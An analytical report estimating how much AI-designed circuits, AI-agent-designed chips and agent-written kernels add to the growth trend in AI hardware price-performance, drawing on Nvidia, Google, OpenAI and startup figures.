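Nvidia's figures give a rough estimate that AI-designed circuits saved about 0.02 percent of the H100's area. Nvidia says that its Hopper architecture, on which the H100 is based, contains nearly 13,000 such circuits. One of the 64-bit adders in its post covers 31.4 square micrometres. If all 13,000 circuits were that size, they would cover 0.41 square millimetres. If each was also 25 percent smaller than the circuit it replaced, the total saving would be 0.14 square millimetres on a chip of 814 square millimetres.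 The real circuits vary in size, and some may be encoders or counters instead of adders. But if the average circuit were ten times as large, the saving would still be below 0.2 percent of the chip.

The count of thirteen thousand circuits therefore reflects how willingly Nvidia uses them, but it is a misleading measure of how much they matter to the chip. Some of the circuits may also have raised the clock speed, but Nvidia has not reported this.

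Zuo and colleagues measured how much their adders improved a larger circuit. They built a grid of 256 small multiply-and-add units, the kind of structure that does most of the arithmetic in a TPU, and replaced the two adders in each unit with their own. The whole grid shrank by 1.6 to 2.5 percent with commercial layout tools and by 0.9 to 2.9 percent with open-source ones. Its delay fell by less than 1 percent with the commercial tools but by 7 and 10 percent with the open-source ones. A grid like this is only part of an AI chip, so the whole chip would gain less.

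Google has published this kind of calculation for software. AlphaEvolve made one of the programs used in training Gemini 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. If 23 percent faster means 1.23 times the speed, the program accounted for about 5 percent of the training time. Google could also publish the savings in its TPU circuit and in the whole chip without revealing the design.

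Improving the standard cells could have a wider effect, since they make up nearly all of a chip's logic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*, Nvidia now uses a reinforcement learning system called NB-Cell to adapt its library of 2,500 to 3,000 cells to each new manufacturing process. That work used to take eight engineers about ten months. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, says AI sometimes beats human designers, but the main gain reported is time. The time saved gets a chip out sooner only if the team would otherwise have been waiting for the cells.

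### OpenAI's figures for Jalapeño

OpenAI has given more numbers than Google. When it announced its Jalapeño chip in June 2026, OpenAI (2026) said only that its models had sped up parts of the design and optimisation. Its engineers presented figures at the Hot Chips conference in August. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports a 56 percent improvement in PPA (power, performance and area) over a human baseline for a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers, and a 10 percent reduction in the area of the matrix unit. The 56 percent could be an improvement in power, speed, area or some mixture of them. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) also reports an 8 percent reduction in the area of the vector units, which apply one operation to many numbers at once.

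These gains are for whole blocks, so they are more informative than a figure for a single adder. The gain shrinks from 56 percent on a multiplier to 10 percent on the unit that multiplies matrices, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Shan and colleagues note that OpenAI did not state the manufacturing, voltage and temperature conditions behind the area savings. They describe the AI-assisted blocks as improvements on the "initial blocks". If those were early drafts, engineers would probably have improved them before tape-out anyway.

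OpenAI has not said how much of the chip the matrix and vector units occupy. Even if they filled it, the chip would shrink by at most 10 percent. In another invented example, if the matrix units took a quarter of the chip and the vector units a tenth, the chip would shrink by 3.3 percent. OpenAI could instead use the saved area for more computing units, and it says AI's work on the arithmetic circuits let it fit more computing performance into the chip.

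The gains reported for the finished chip are much larger. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as the Nvidia systems it was compared with. OpenAI attributes this to designing the chip, memory, network and software together around language models, and does not say how much the AI-made circuits contributed. Reductions of 8 and 10 percent in the area of some blocks could explain only a small part of the gain.

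Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described the area reductions as "massive". According to Maginative's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips*, he said that the models start with components people have already optimised and find further improvements, that human engineers would eventually have found most of these, and that the AI saved weeks or months. If so, the benefit of AI for most of the improvements is an earlier chip, or a better chip by a fixed deadline, and the size of that benefit depends on how long the engineers would have kept looking.

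## Accelerators and processors designed by AI agents in 2026

Nvidia and Google used AI to improve a few circuits in chips their engineers designed. In 2026, some small teams had AI agents write most of a chip's design. Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, published two such designs: Redwood, an accelerator (a chip specialised for running AI models), and Frostbite, a general-purpose processor. FeSens, a developer on the code-sharing site GitHub, published a third, *openTPU*. Nobody has manufactured any of the three, so Architect Labs' claims to beat commercial chips rest on estimates. There is much better evidence that agents can design a small working chip quickly.

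Redwood and openTPU run on real hardware, in field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. A team can therefore test a design without paying a factory to make it, but the design runs slower and uses more power than it would in a chip made for it.

| | Redwood | openTPU | Frostbite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maker | Architect Labs | FeSens | Architect Labs |
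| Purpose | AI models in robots and drones | AI models | General computing |
| Ran on | FPGA at 250 MHz | FPGA card | Simulation |
| Main result | 3.4 times the performance per watt (projected) | 4 to 86 tokens per second (measured) | 4.59 times the performance per watt (simulated) |
| Compared with | Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano | Its own simulator | Unnamed processor core |
| Public | Paper | Circuit code, simulator and compiler | Research post |
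| Manufactured | No | No | No |

### Redwood

Architect Labs announced itself in June 2026 with $24 million in funding. Its backers include Jeff Dean, the senior author of Google's AlphaChip paper, according to The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M*. Two human architects wrote the specification for Redwood, the company's chip design. The company reports in *Redwood* (2026) that its AI system then produced the RTL code, the tests, the formal proofs, the firmware and the small programs that do the arithmetic of AI models in under two weeks. When the architects changed the specification, the system could revise and recheck the design and load it onto an FPGA in under 48 hours, except where whole-chip runs had to wait for conventional design tools.

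For every block, the tests covered at least 95 percent of the code and planned behaviour. Architect Labs also says that the first version it moved from simulation to the FPGA had no bugs. But a test counts towards coverage even if it checks for the wrong answer. One AI system wrote both the design and the tests, so it could have misread the specification in the same way in both.

Running real AI models is a more independent check. Redwood Nano, the low-power version, runs Llama and Qwen models with billions of parameters on an AMD Versal FPGA, and the company demonstrated it at the Design Automation Conference. A serious arithmetic error would probably have made the models' output nonsense, but rare bugs that these models never trigger could remain.

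Architect Labs' performance claim goes beyond what it tested on the FPGA. The company projects that Redwood, made in Samsung's 8-nanometre process, would have 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, at 1.9 times lower power. Together these give 3.3 times the performance per watt; it reports 3.4, presumably from unrounded numbers. The company measured the Jetson's figures but estimated Redwood's, and the analyst Jon Peddie calls the project "a prototype and a projection" in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*.

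### openTPU

FeSens makes more modest claims for openTPU and backs them with more evidence. The circuit code, simulator and compiler are public, so anyone with the same FPGA card, an Inspur board with a Kintex-7 FPGA and an old type of memory (DDR3), can repeat the tests. According to *AIが自分のための推論チップを作るまで*, a Japanese summary of the project by technews (2026), openTPU's output matched the simulator's bit for bit. On one model, Gemma 4 E2B, it also matched the output of standard AI software.

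The summary gives speeds in tokens (words or parts of words) per second. For the smallest model, LFM2.5-230M, FeSens reports 59.0 on the card and a wall-clock speed of 52.3, which includes delays outside the card. Many hardware announcements give only the higher figure.

The speeds also show that memory bandwidth limits the card. A conventional language model must read nearly all of its parameters from memory to generate each token. If each parameter takes one byte (8 bits), multiplying the number of parameters by the tokens generated per second gives the approximate memory traffic in bytes per second.

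| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens per second | Memory traffic (gigabytes per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LFM2.5-230M | 0.23 | 59.0 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 21.6 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2.0 | 8.02 | 16.0 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 2.6 | 6.05 | 15.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 3.99 | 15.2 |

The largest model is more than 16 times the size of the smallest, yet memory traffic stays between 13 and 16 gigabytes per second. Memory therefore probably limits the speed, so better arithmetic circuits would barely change it. Storing most of Qwen3.5-2B's parameters in 4 bits each reduced the amount of data to read and raised the model's speed from 8.02 to 12.09 tokens per second.

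### From an FPGA to a finished chip

To project a chip's speed, engineers count the clock cycles that a task takes on the FPGA and divide by the clock speed they expect the finished chip to reach:

time = cycles / clock speed

If one token takes 25 million cycles, an FPGA at 250 MHz generates 10 tokens per second, and the same circuit at 1 GHz would generate 40. Power needs a separate calculation, because an FPGA spends much of its energy on the circuitry that makes it rewirable. Engineers usually record how often the design's signals switch and combine that with a model of the energy each gate and wire would use in the new process. Architect Labs says it calibrated its projections with FPGA measurements. Those measurements can make the cycle counts and signal activity reliable, but they cannot establish the circuit's clock speed or power use at 8 nanometres.

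A design can fall far short of its target clock speed once software has routed its wires. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) reports an extreme case, an accelerator with a target of 100 MHz that could run at only 5.76 MHz after routing. The team used free tools and an old 130-nanometre process and had not written the code for speed, so a professional team would come much closer. Until a design is routed, its clock speed is an assumption, and any error in it changes the projected throughput in proportion.

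A faster clock does not make the memory faster. If a chip spends half its time waiting for memory, quadrupling its clock speed makes it only 1.6 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

Apex Compute, which makes a rival accelerator for small devices, publishes enough detail for outsiders to rebuild its projection. One of its engines, running on an FPGA at 333 MHz, is about twice as fast as the Orin Nano. Its planned chip has two engines at 1.6 GHz, which gives

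2 × 2 × (1,600 / 333) ≈ 19

times the Orin Nano's speed, close to the 20 that the company advertises. The projection assumes 100 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. But the Orin Nano already has 68, or 102 in its faster configuration, according to *Aero-VPA* (2026), a paper on controlling drones. At 68 gigabytes per second, the same paper calculates, one pass through a 3-billion-parameter model takes at least 88 milliseconds, which limits the module to about 11 tokens per second. A chip with 100 gigabytes per second could not write tokens 20 times as fast as that with the same model in the same number format. For the factor of 20 to hold, the Orin Nano would have to leave most of its bandwidth unused, or the gain would have to come from other parts of the work.

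The same question applies to Redwood, and the paper's abstract does not give the memory bandwidth of either Redwood or the Jetson. If the Jetson had 68 gigabytes per second and the projected Redwood had 102, memory alone could account for a factor of 1.5 out of the 1.75.

Memory can also make a projection too low. With the Orin Nano's memory, openTPU would be roughly 4 to 7 times as fast if its circuits could keep up.

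The Redwood abstract does not list the parts that its power estimate includes. The Jetson Orin Nano is a complete small computer, with a processor and 8 gigabytes of memory, so an estimate for an accelerator alone would leave out power that the finished product has to use. Suppose the Jetson draws 15 watts, 6 of them outside the part that does the AI arithmetic. A power draw 1.9 times lower would be 7.9 watts. If that figure covered only the accelerator and the missing parts added 6 watts, the total would be 13.9 watts, and the gain in performance per watt would fall from 3.3 times to 1.9 times.

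Some researchers disclose such gaps. *FORGE* (2026) compares a measured Nvidia H100 with a simulated addition to the chip. The researchers warn that their power figure excludes the overhead of wiring the new unit into the processor, and that they modelled the unit in a generic 7-nanometre process although Nvidia makes the H100 in a commercial 4-nanometre one. *What the Architect Owns*, a textbook chapter, cautions designers against treating a quick estimate of average power as sign-off evidence.

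Measuring both chips in a comparison avoids most of these problems. *Cruella* (2026) compares an AMD FPGA card with an Nvidia A40 graphics processor by running language models on both, with five measured runs of each setup. The Nvidia chip ran software tuned for the task, and its results were precise to within 1.5 percent for time per token and 2.9 percent for power. The FPGA's power figure still leaves out the host computer, but the comparison does not rely on estimates for an unbuilt chip.

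### How the comparison chip changes the result

Another chapter of the same textbook, *Design Loops, Design Spaces, and Architectural Claims*, advises readers to look for an explicit workload, baseline and body of evidence before trusting a claim about a new chip. Architect Labs chose the Orin Nano as Redwood's baseline. That is reasonable, because Samsung makes the Orin Nano in the same class of process as Redwood's, and Nvidia sells it to the robot and drone makers that Redwood is for. It is also near the bottom of Nvidia's range. Nvidia lists the current version at $249 with 67 trillion operations per second, compared with 275 trillion for the larger AGX Orin.

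In late 2024 NVIDIA released a software update that raised the Orin Nano's clock speeds and made popular models run 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. If Architect Labs measured a module in its original mode, Redwood's throughput would be 1.03 to 1.35 times that of an updated module, rather than 1.75 times. Redwood's advantage in performance per watt would shrink less, because the faster mode also uses more power.

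Nvidia announced the Orin Nano 2, the successor to its Orin Nano, in the same week as Redwood. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, reports that Nvidia promises twice the performance of the updated module, or 40 percent less power at equal performance, in the first half of 2027. If the updated module was Redwood's baseline, the successor would have more throughput than Redwood, and Redwood's lead in performance per watt would fall from 3.4 to about 2. Nvidia's figures, like Redwood's, are promises from the chip's maker, but Redwood would have to compete with the chips on sale when a factory could deliver it.

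Other companies already sell chips that are faster than the Orin Nano. In Apex Compute's comparison, Axelera's Metis runs at 2.2 times the Orin Nano's speed and SiMa.ai's Modalix at 2.4 times. The chart combines results from different language models, so it is only a rough guide. Even so, Redwood's projected speed of 1.75 times the Orin Nano's is not unusual for a specialised chip, and the main argument for Redwood is its lower power use.

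### Frostbite's held-out programs

Architect Labs announced Frostbite on 18 November 2026. Its test of the design is better than Redwood's in one important way, because Architect Labs kept some of the test programs from the agents until the end.

Frostbite uses interaction nets, an idea from 1990. An interaction net represents a program as a web of connected nodes, and the processor runs the program by repeatedly rewriting pairs of nodes. No two of these pairs overlap, so the hardware can rewrite them in any order, or all at once, and get the same result. A conventional fast processor, by contrast, spends much of its circuitry working out which instructions can safely run at the same time. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) gives the example of finding ways to place five queens on a five-by-five chessboard. The search takes 3,183 rewrites, but the longest chain of rewrites that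 must run in sequence is 262, so about 12 can run at once on average.

Architect Labs chose 25 programs for tasks such as sorting, compression and encryption, and let the agents tune the design on ten of them. The agents began with a 141-page proposal, which the company deleted once the first circuit code showed that many of its numbers were wrong. The agents then proposed changes and tested them on a fast software model of the chip. The company says it considered 58 design ideas and kept 37 (Faisal, 2026, *AI Designed a CPU From Scratch*).

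Each time agents keep a change because it raises the score on ten programs, they risk keeping one that helps only those ten. This is the same selection effect that makes the best of 90 layouts look like progress. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports how large the difference was. Frostbite had 6.02 times the performance per watt of the comparison core on the ten tuned programs and 3.83 times on the 15 held-out ones. The headline figure of 4.59 matches the geometric mean of all 25:

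6.02^(10/25) × 3.83^(15/25) ≈ 4.59

Without the held-out programs, the company would have had only the 6.02 figure, which is 57 percent higher than the 3.83 measured on programs the agents had not seen. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to how Frostbite would perform on new software, and the better one to quote.

The gap does not prove that the agents overfitted, because the two sets differ in other ways. Three of the ten tuned programs split into many independent pieces, which suits interaction nets, but only three of the 15 held-out programs do. Architect Labs could check for overfitting by running an early version of the design on both sets now that the work is finished. If the early version shows the same gap, the held-out programs are harder for this kind of processor.

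Even 3.83 could be too high for everyday software. The company chose the held-out programs itself, from the same five categories as the tuned ones. It also ran three standard programs at a sixty-fourth of their usual size to make exploration practical. Frostbite saves power by keeping data in small memories beside its processing units instead of in large caches, and small problems make that approach look better.

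The comparison core is hard to judge because, according to TechSpot, Architect Labs won't name it, citing legal reasons. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the comparison, as with the design software whose licences forbid published benchmarks. Architect Labs calls it a modern superscalar core, meaning that it can start several instructions at once. TechSpot adds that it starts them strictly in program order, like the small cores that phones use for background tasks. Such cores are slow but use little energy, so they are a fairly demanding baseline for performance per watt but an easy one for speed. A good result against one is weak evidence of how Frostbite would compare with the fast processors in servers.

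The agents took Frostbite as far as a finished layout, but all the results come from simulation, at 7 nanometres according to *Frostbite, la CPU progettata dall'AI promette 4,59x per watt* (Dosi, 2026). The power figures have the same weaknesses as Redwood's, and unlike Redwood's, the cycle counts have not been checked on an FPGA. Frostbite can't run existing software for Intel, AMD or Arm processors, so programmers would have to rewrite their code in a new language called Vine. Architect Labs plans to let the public run programs on an FPGA version. Outsiders could then test programs that the company did not choose, but the power figures would still be estimates.

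### Less design time, for small chips

The claim about design time does not depend on any of these projections. Redwood Nano works on an FPGA, and other teams report similar design speeds. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent from the startup Verkor that took a processor able to run Linux from concept to a layout ready for the factory in 12 hours. Verkor's agent later built an AI accelerator in 80 hours, according to a paper cited in *CHIA* (2026). In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one person directing agents in evenings and weekends went from an empty code repository to tape-out in five weeks. That chip, a small neural network, went to a community "shuttle", which shares a manufacturing run among many small designs.

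Together, these cases make a large cut in design time for small chips believable. It is less clear how much sooner a product would arrive, because Redwood's two weeks cover the steps from a written specification to a working FPGA, but not layout in Samsung's process, sign-off, manufacturing or the testing of finished chips. For example, if a small chip normally takes 12 months, including six for writing and checking the code, and agents cut those six months to two weeks, the project would take 6.5 months and finish 1.8 times as fast. Layout may also take less time, since Verkor's and Frostbite's agents produced layouts too.

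A short design cycle is most useful for chips that serve a narrow purpose and run workloads that change quickly. A company could make a chip for one robot's AI model, a project that could never have justified a team of a hundred engineers, and the chip could be useful without beating Nvidia's best.

Beating the best data-centre chips is a different task. Chen (2026) notes in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* that robots and other small devices often serve one stream of requests at a time, unlike the cloud. Data-centre chips process many users' requests together, on much larger models, and need fast stacked memory and links between thousands of chips. None of the three projects tested such memory or links. Architect Labs says that Redwood could scale into a larger data-centre chip, but it has not shown one. Existing data-centre chips are also much harder to beat, because large teams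 have refined them over many generations.

The closest data-centre case is OpenAI's Jalapeño, which human engineers designed with AI assistance. *'This is how AI should be used'* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI halved the typical development time, a much smaller saving than the startups report for their small designs.

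## Where the gains in AI chips have come from

Data-centre chips were improving quickly long before AI agents began designing small processors. AI design tools speed up hardware progress only if they produce gains beyond that trend. Most past gains came from changes such as shorter number formats, specialised instructions and larger systems, while published AI tools mostly work on layout and circuit details.

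### The trend a forecast has to beat

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the price-performance of AI chips has grown 49 percent a year since 2023 (with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years. Its dashboard, *Trends in AI* (2026), still gave that figure in November 2026. Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter, across 24 chip models, by their total cost in 2025 dollars.

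Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

The measure is imperfect because it uses peak speeds from specification sheets and the price of the chip without its server. It also multiplies the number of operations by the length of the numbers in bits, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. The 49 percent therefore leaves out most of the benefit of shorter number formats. Profit margins also affect the measure. Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and on that basis the TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Part of that difference is Nvidia's margin, which a design tool cannot change.

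Peak speed also doesn't account for memory or the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that includes both, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Energy efficiency has grown a little more slowly than price-performance. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) measured chips in a fixed 16-bit format. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance per watt of whole AI supercomputers rose 34 percent a year, almost entirely because of better chips.

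### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Nvidia's Bill Dally has twice broken down the growth in the peak speed of a single Nvidia chip into factors. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), he explained a 1,000-fold gain over about ten years. In a 2026 lecture, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, he explained a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years. He gave no figure for specialised instructions in the lecture, but dividing 5,000 by his other factors leaves a factor of about 13.

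| Source of the gain | 2023 account | 2026 account | Share of the 2026 gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× | 41% |
| Specialised instructions | 12.5× | 13× | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | 8% |
| Two pieces of silicon per chip | None | 2× | 8% |
| Total | 1,000× | 5,000× | 100% |

The factors multiply, so the last column compares their logarithms. A factor of 4 therefore counts twice as much as a factor of 2.

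**Number formats.** To multiply two numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so halving their length cuts the work to about a quarter. Nvidia's chips went from 32-bit numbers to 16, then 8, and now 4. Shorter numbers are less precise, so Nvidia's researchers had to find ways to limit the errors this caused. Blackwell's 4-bit format gives each group of 16 numbers its own scale factor. It also cuts off rare extreme values, so that the available codes cover the common values more finely. Dally says this cut-off alone makes 4 bits almost as good as 6.

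**Specialised instructions.** A chip uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction as well as to do the arithmetic. Dally puts the fetch-and-decode overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in a 45-nanometre process. A 16-bit multiply-and-add uses only 1.5 picojoules for arithmetic, so its two operations take 31.5 picojoules in total, or about 16 each. Nvidia later added an instruction that multiplies small matrices and does 128 operations. It uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic and the same 30 for overhead, or about 1.1 per operation. The saving is roughly 14-fold, close to the factor in the table.

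**Sparsity.** Engineers can set half of a model's weights to zero in a regular pattern and then retrain the model to recover its accuracy. Nvidia's chips skip the multiplications by zero, which doubles their effective speed. Models without this preparation get no benefit.

**Manufacturing and silicon.** Nvidia moved from a 28-nanometre process to a 4-nanometre one. The names suggest a sevenfold improvement, but Dally credits the change with only a threefold one. Nvidia also counts Blackwell as one chip, though it joins two full-size pieces of silicon. Dally said Nvidia had "kind of cheated a little bit", since the doubled speed takes twice the silicon.

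These are one executive's round numbers for peak speed, and performance per dollar has grown less. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 but costs 5.5 times as much, making it about 37 times as cost-effective.

Neither account lists layout as a separate source of gains. Any gain from it is probably included in the factor for manufacturing, which Dally estimated from performance per watt. That factor is 3 over 12 years, or less than 10 percent a year, and it would have to cover new manufacturing processes as well as better layouts and better small circuits.

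### Eight years of Google's chips

Google has published a similar record for its own chips in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), which compares the 2017 TPU v2 with the 2025 Ironwood. Peak speed per chip rose about 100-fold. The number of chips in a "pod", the supercomputer Google builds from them, rose 36-fold, from 256 to 9,216. Together, these changes increased the pod's peak speed about 3,600-fold. The paper gives the growth rate as nearly 100 percent a year, but a 3,600-fold increase over eight years is about 178 percent a year.

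Power explains much of the increase. An Ironwood pod has 123 times the power rating of a TPU v2 pod, and its performance per watt is 29 times as high. Per chip, the power rating rose 3.4 times. Ironwood also gets its top speed with 8-bit numbers, while TPU v2 used 16-bit ones, which accounts for a factor of 2. The hundredfold gain per chip therefore splits into

100 ≈ 2 (number format) × 3.4 (power) × 14.7 (performance per watt in the same format)

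The 14.7-fold gain works out to about 40 percent a year, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for leading chips in general. It reflects both the move from a 16-nanometre process to finer ones and any improvement from better layouts and circuits.

Memory capacity and bandwidth each grew roughly tenfold from TPU v2 to Ironwood, capacity from 16 to 192 gigabytes and bandwidth from 700 to 7,300 gigabytes per second. Google used eight stacks of memory chips instead of two and bought newer generations of memory. Bandwidth grew much less than peak speed, so Ironwood has about a tenth as much bandwidth per peak operation as TPU v2. Shorter numbers make up for part of this difference because they take less bandwidth to move.

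Google and Nvidia disagree somewhat about what produced the gains. Jouppi and colleagues write that the TPU's basic design has hardly changed since 2017, and that its parts mainly became faster, larger and more numerous. Dally gives most of the credit to new formats and instructions. Much of the difference comes from where each company started. Google built TPU v2 for neural networks, with 16-bit arithmetic and large matrix units. Nvidia's 2012 chip was designed for graphics and scientific computing, so Dally's total includes the one-time gain from adapting a general chip to AI.

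Google's marketing gives AI a larger role than the technical paper by Jouppi and colleagues does. *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* describes the chip as "designed for AI with AI". Jouppi and colleagues list six design decisions that proved most important, including matrix units, short number formats and stacked memory, and none of the six concerns layout. The TPU v5p, which contains 15 AlphaChip layouts, had only about 6 percent better peak performance per watt than the TPU v4. Ironwood then reached 5.6 times the v5p's figure. The layouts may have saved power in the v5p, but they clearly did not determine how much efficiency improved from one generation to the next.

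### What the AI tools work on

AlphaChip, DSO.ai, PrefixRL and AlphaEvolve improve the layout or circuits of a chip after engineers have chosen its main features. In the published cases from shipped chips, people chose the number formats, the instructions, the amount of memory and the size of the system. AlphaEvolve removed spare bits from one TPU circuit but did not change the number format.

Three cases are partial exceptions. Frostbite's agents proposed changes to the processor's architecture, though only in simulation. Nvidia's NB-Cell may help the company move to a new manufacturing process sooner. Cadence sells an agent for packaging, which connects silicon and memory in one module, but it reports that the work is faster, not that the modules are better.

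An AI system could invent a better number format. That would support the forecasts much more strongly than another layout gain would, because, by Dally's account, a single halving of number length has brought a gain of 2 to 4 times.

Some of the earlier sources of gains may be running out. Dally said in 2026 that the industry has already taken the easy steps in number formats, although he expects formats well below 4 bits. *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026) also quotes him on "diminishing returns" from manufacturing. If gains from these sources slow, AI tools would have to supply new ones just to keep price-performance growing at 49 percent.

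### Faster software on the same chips

Reported gains are larger when AI agents rewrite the software that runs on existing chips. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that writes kernels, the small programs that each carry out a single operation on a TPU, such as one step of a language model. One agent plans a kernel. Others write it, test and tune it on a real TPU, measure where the time goes, and feed the results into the next plan. The system locks the tests before it starts, so the agents cannot pass by weakening them.

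On eight kernels from production software, Wang and colleagues report an average speedup over the ordinary compiler's output of 2.32 times for the agents' kernels and 2.02 times for kernels written by human experts. Averaging the paper's results for each kernel gives higher figures, 2.69 for the agents and 2.43 for the experts, and they do not explain the difference. Most of the agents' speedup is the known benefit of writing a kernel by hand, and their lead over the experts is 11 to 15 percent, depending on which averages are used.

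Even that lead depends on one kernel, for "paged attention", where the agents reached a speedup of 6.74 times and the expert 2.41. Without it, the agents would average 2.36 and the experts 2.43. Leaving out the experts' best case instead would widen the agents' lead to about a third. The agents also had five attempts at each kernel, and the researchers kept the fastest correct one. Across all 50 test programs, the best of five attempts gave a speedup of 1.62 times, while the median single attempt gave 1.39.

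Reddi, Hong and colleagues (2026) built a good human baseline for *JAXBench* by taking experts' kernels from a public Google library and tuning their settings. The MaxKernel agents cut the running time of a separate expert-written kernel by 8.7 percent.

Other teams report gains of similar size for Nvidia-style graphics processors. In a 2026 contest, the kernel from *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) ran 1.71 times as fast as the one in FlashInfer, a widely used library. Code from PyTorch's *KernelAgent* ran an average of 1.56 times as fast as the default compiler's output on 100 test programs. Engineers were already finding gains like these without agents. Dally says six months of software tuning made Nvidia's H100 2.5 to 3 times as fast on the same benchmarks.

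The gain from a faster kernel also depends on the kernel's share of a model's running time. If a kernel takes 20 percent of that time, making it 2.69 times as fast speeds up the model by 14 percent. If an expert had already written that kernel and the agents' version is 11 percent faster, the model speeds up by 2 percent. Agents therefore help more with operations that no expert has had time to optimise.

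An agent can test a software kernel on the real chip in minutes, and a company can then install it on every chip it already owns, whereas a better chip layout can't be used until the next tape-out. Epoch AI's 49 percent counts only peak hardware speed, so it excludes these software gains. AI could therefore be raising the useful output of chips without changing the hardware trend.

### Converting a gain into months

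To compare a design gain with the trend, it helps to ask how long ordinary progress would take to deliver the same gain. If price-performance grows at a yearly rate *g*, it reaches 1 + *p* times its starting level after *m* months, where

(1 + *g*)^(*m*/12) = 1 + *p*

Taking logarithms gives

*m* = 12 × ln(1 + *p*) / ln(1 + *g*)

At the older rate of 40 percent a year, a 3 percent gain equals about 1 month of progress, a 10 percent gain 3.4 months and a 25 percent gain 8 months. At Epoch AI's latest rate of 49 percent, each equals less time. The table also covers the two ends of Epoch AI's confidence interval.

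| One-off gain | Months at 36% a year | Months at 40% | Months at 49% | Months at 66% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 8.7 | 8.0 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

The gain *p* has to be for the whole system. Nvidia's best adder was 25 percent smaller, but all such circuits in the H100 together were roughly estimated to save 0.02 percent of the chip's area. If the chip's price fell by that much, it would be worth about four hours of progress, not the 6.7 months that a 25 percent gain would be worth. A better layout that saves 0.6 percent of a chip's power is worth about a week of progress at the 40 percent trend in energy efficiency. The 14 percent software speedup in the example above would be worth four months.

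### One-off and recurring gains

A one-off gain moves the whole curve forward by *m* months but doesn't change its slope. A company that gains 3 percent by adopting a better layout tool in 2026 is still about a month ahead in 2036.

A gain that recurs with each generation changes the growth rate. If each new chip gains an extra *p* and generations are *T* years apart, the yearly rate becomes

(1 + *g*) × (1 + *p*)^(1/*T*) − 1

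If a new chip comes out every two years, an extra 3 percent per generation raises price-performance growth from 49 to about 51 percent a year. After ten years, price-performance would be 16 percent higher than on the old trend, a lead of about 4.4 months. An extra 10 percent per generation raises growth to 56 percent and the ten-year lead to about 14 months.

A design tool with a fixed advantage over engineers adds to growth only once. Suppose its layouts are always 3 percent better than an engineer's. The first chip gains 3 percent over its predecessor because of the tool. The second chip has the same advantage, but the first chip already had it, so the tool adds nothing to the improvement between them. To add 3 percent with each chip, the tool's layouts would have to be 3 percent better than an engineer's on the first chip, about 6 percent better on the second and about 9 percent better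 on the third.

Google DeepMind has reported that AlphaChip's lead over its engineers grew with each TPU generation. That pattern would support forecasts of faster AI hardware, but the lead was measured in wire length. Layout tools also can't do better than the best possible arrangement of a given circuit. If engineers' layouts are already within 10 percent of that, all future layout tools together can add about 10 percent, or three months of progress. Nvidia kept up its long run of gains by moving to new sources as old ones ran out, for example by adding matrix instructions and then sparsity.

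Some gains from AI-assisted design are already in the trend, because Epoch AI's data include the H100, which contains AI-designed circuits, and the TPU v6e, which contains AlphaChip layouts. Adding the published gains from those chips to the 49 percent would count them twice.

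## Forecasts in which AI speeds up its own hardware

When Google's *Nature* paper appeared in 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, asked people who knew the chip industry whether it would change the pace of AI. He guessed that it would not. He expected AI-made layouts to give about 10 percent more training computation per dollar in the first year, another 5 percent in the second, 2.5 percent in the third and so on, as engineers used up the easy improvements. Compounded, these gains level off at about 21 percent, or roughly six months of progress at the current rate of 49 percent a year estimated by Epoch AI.

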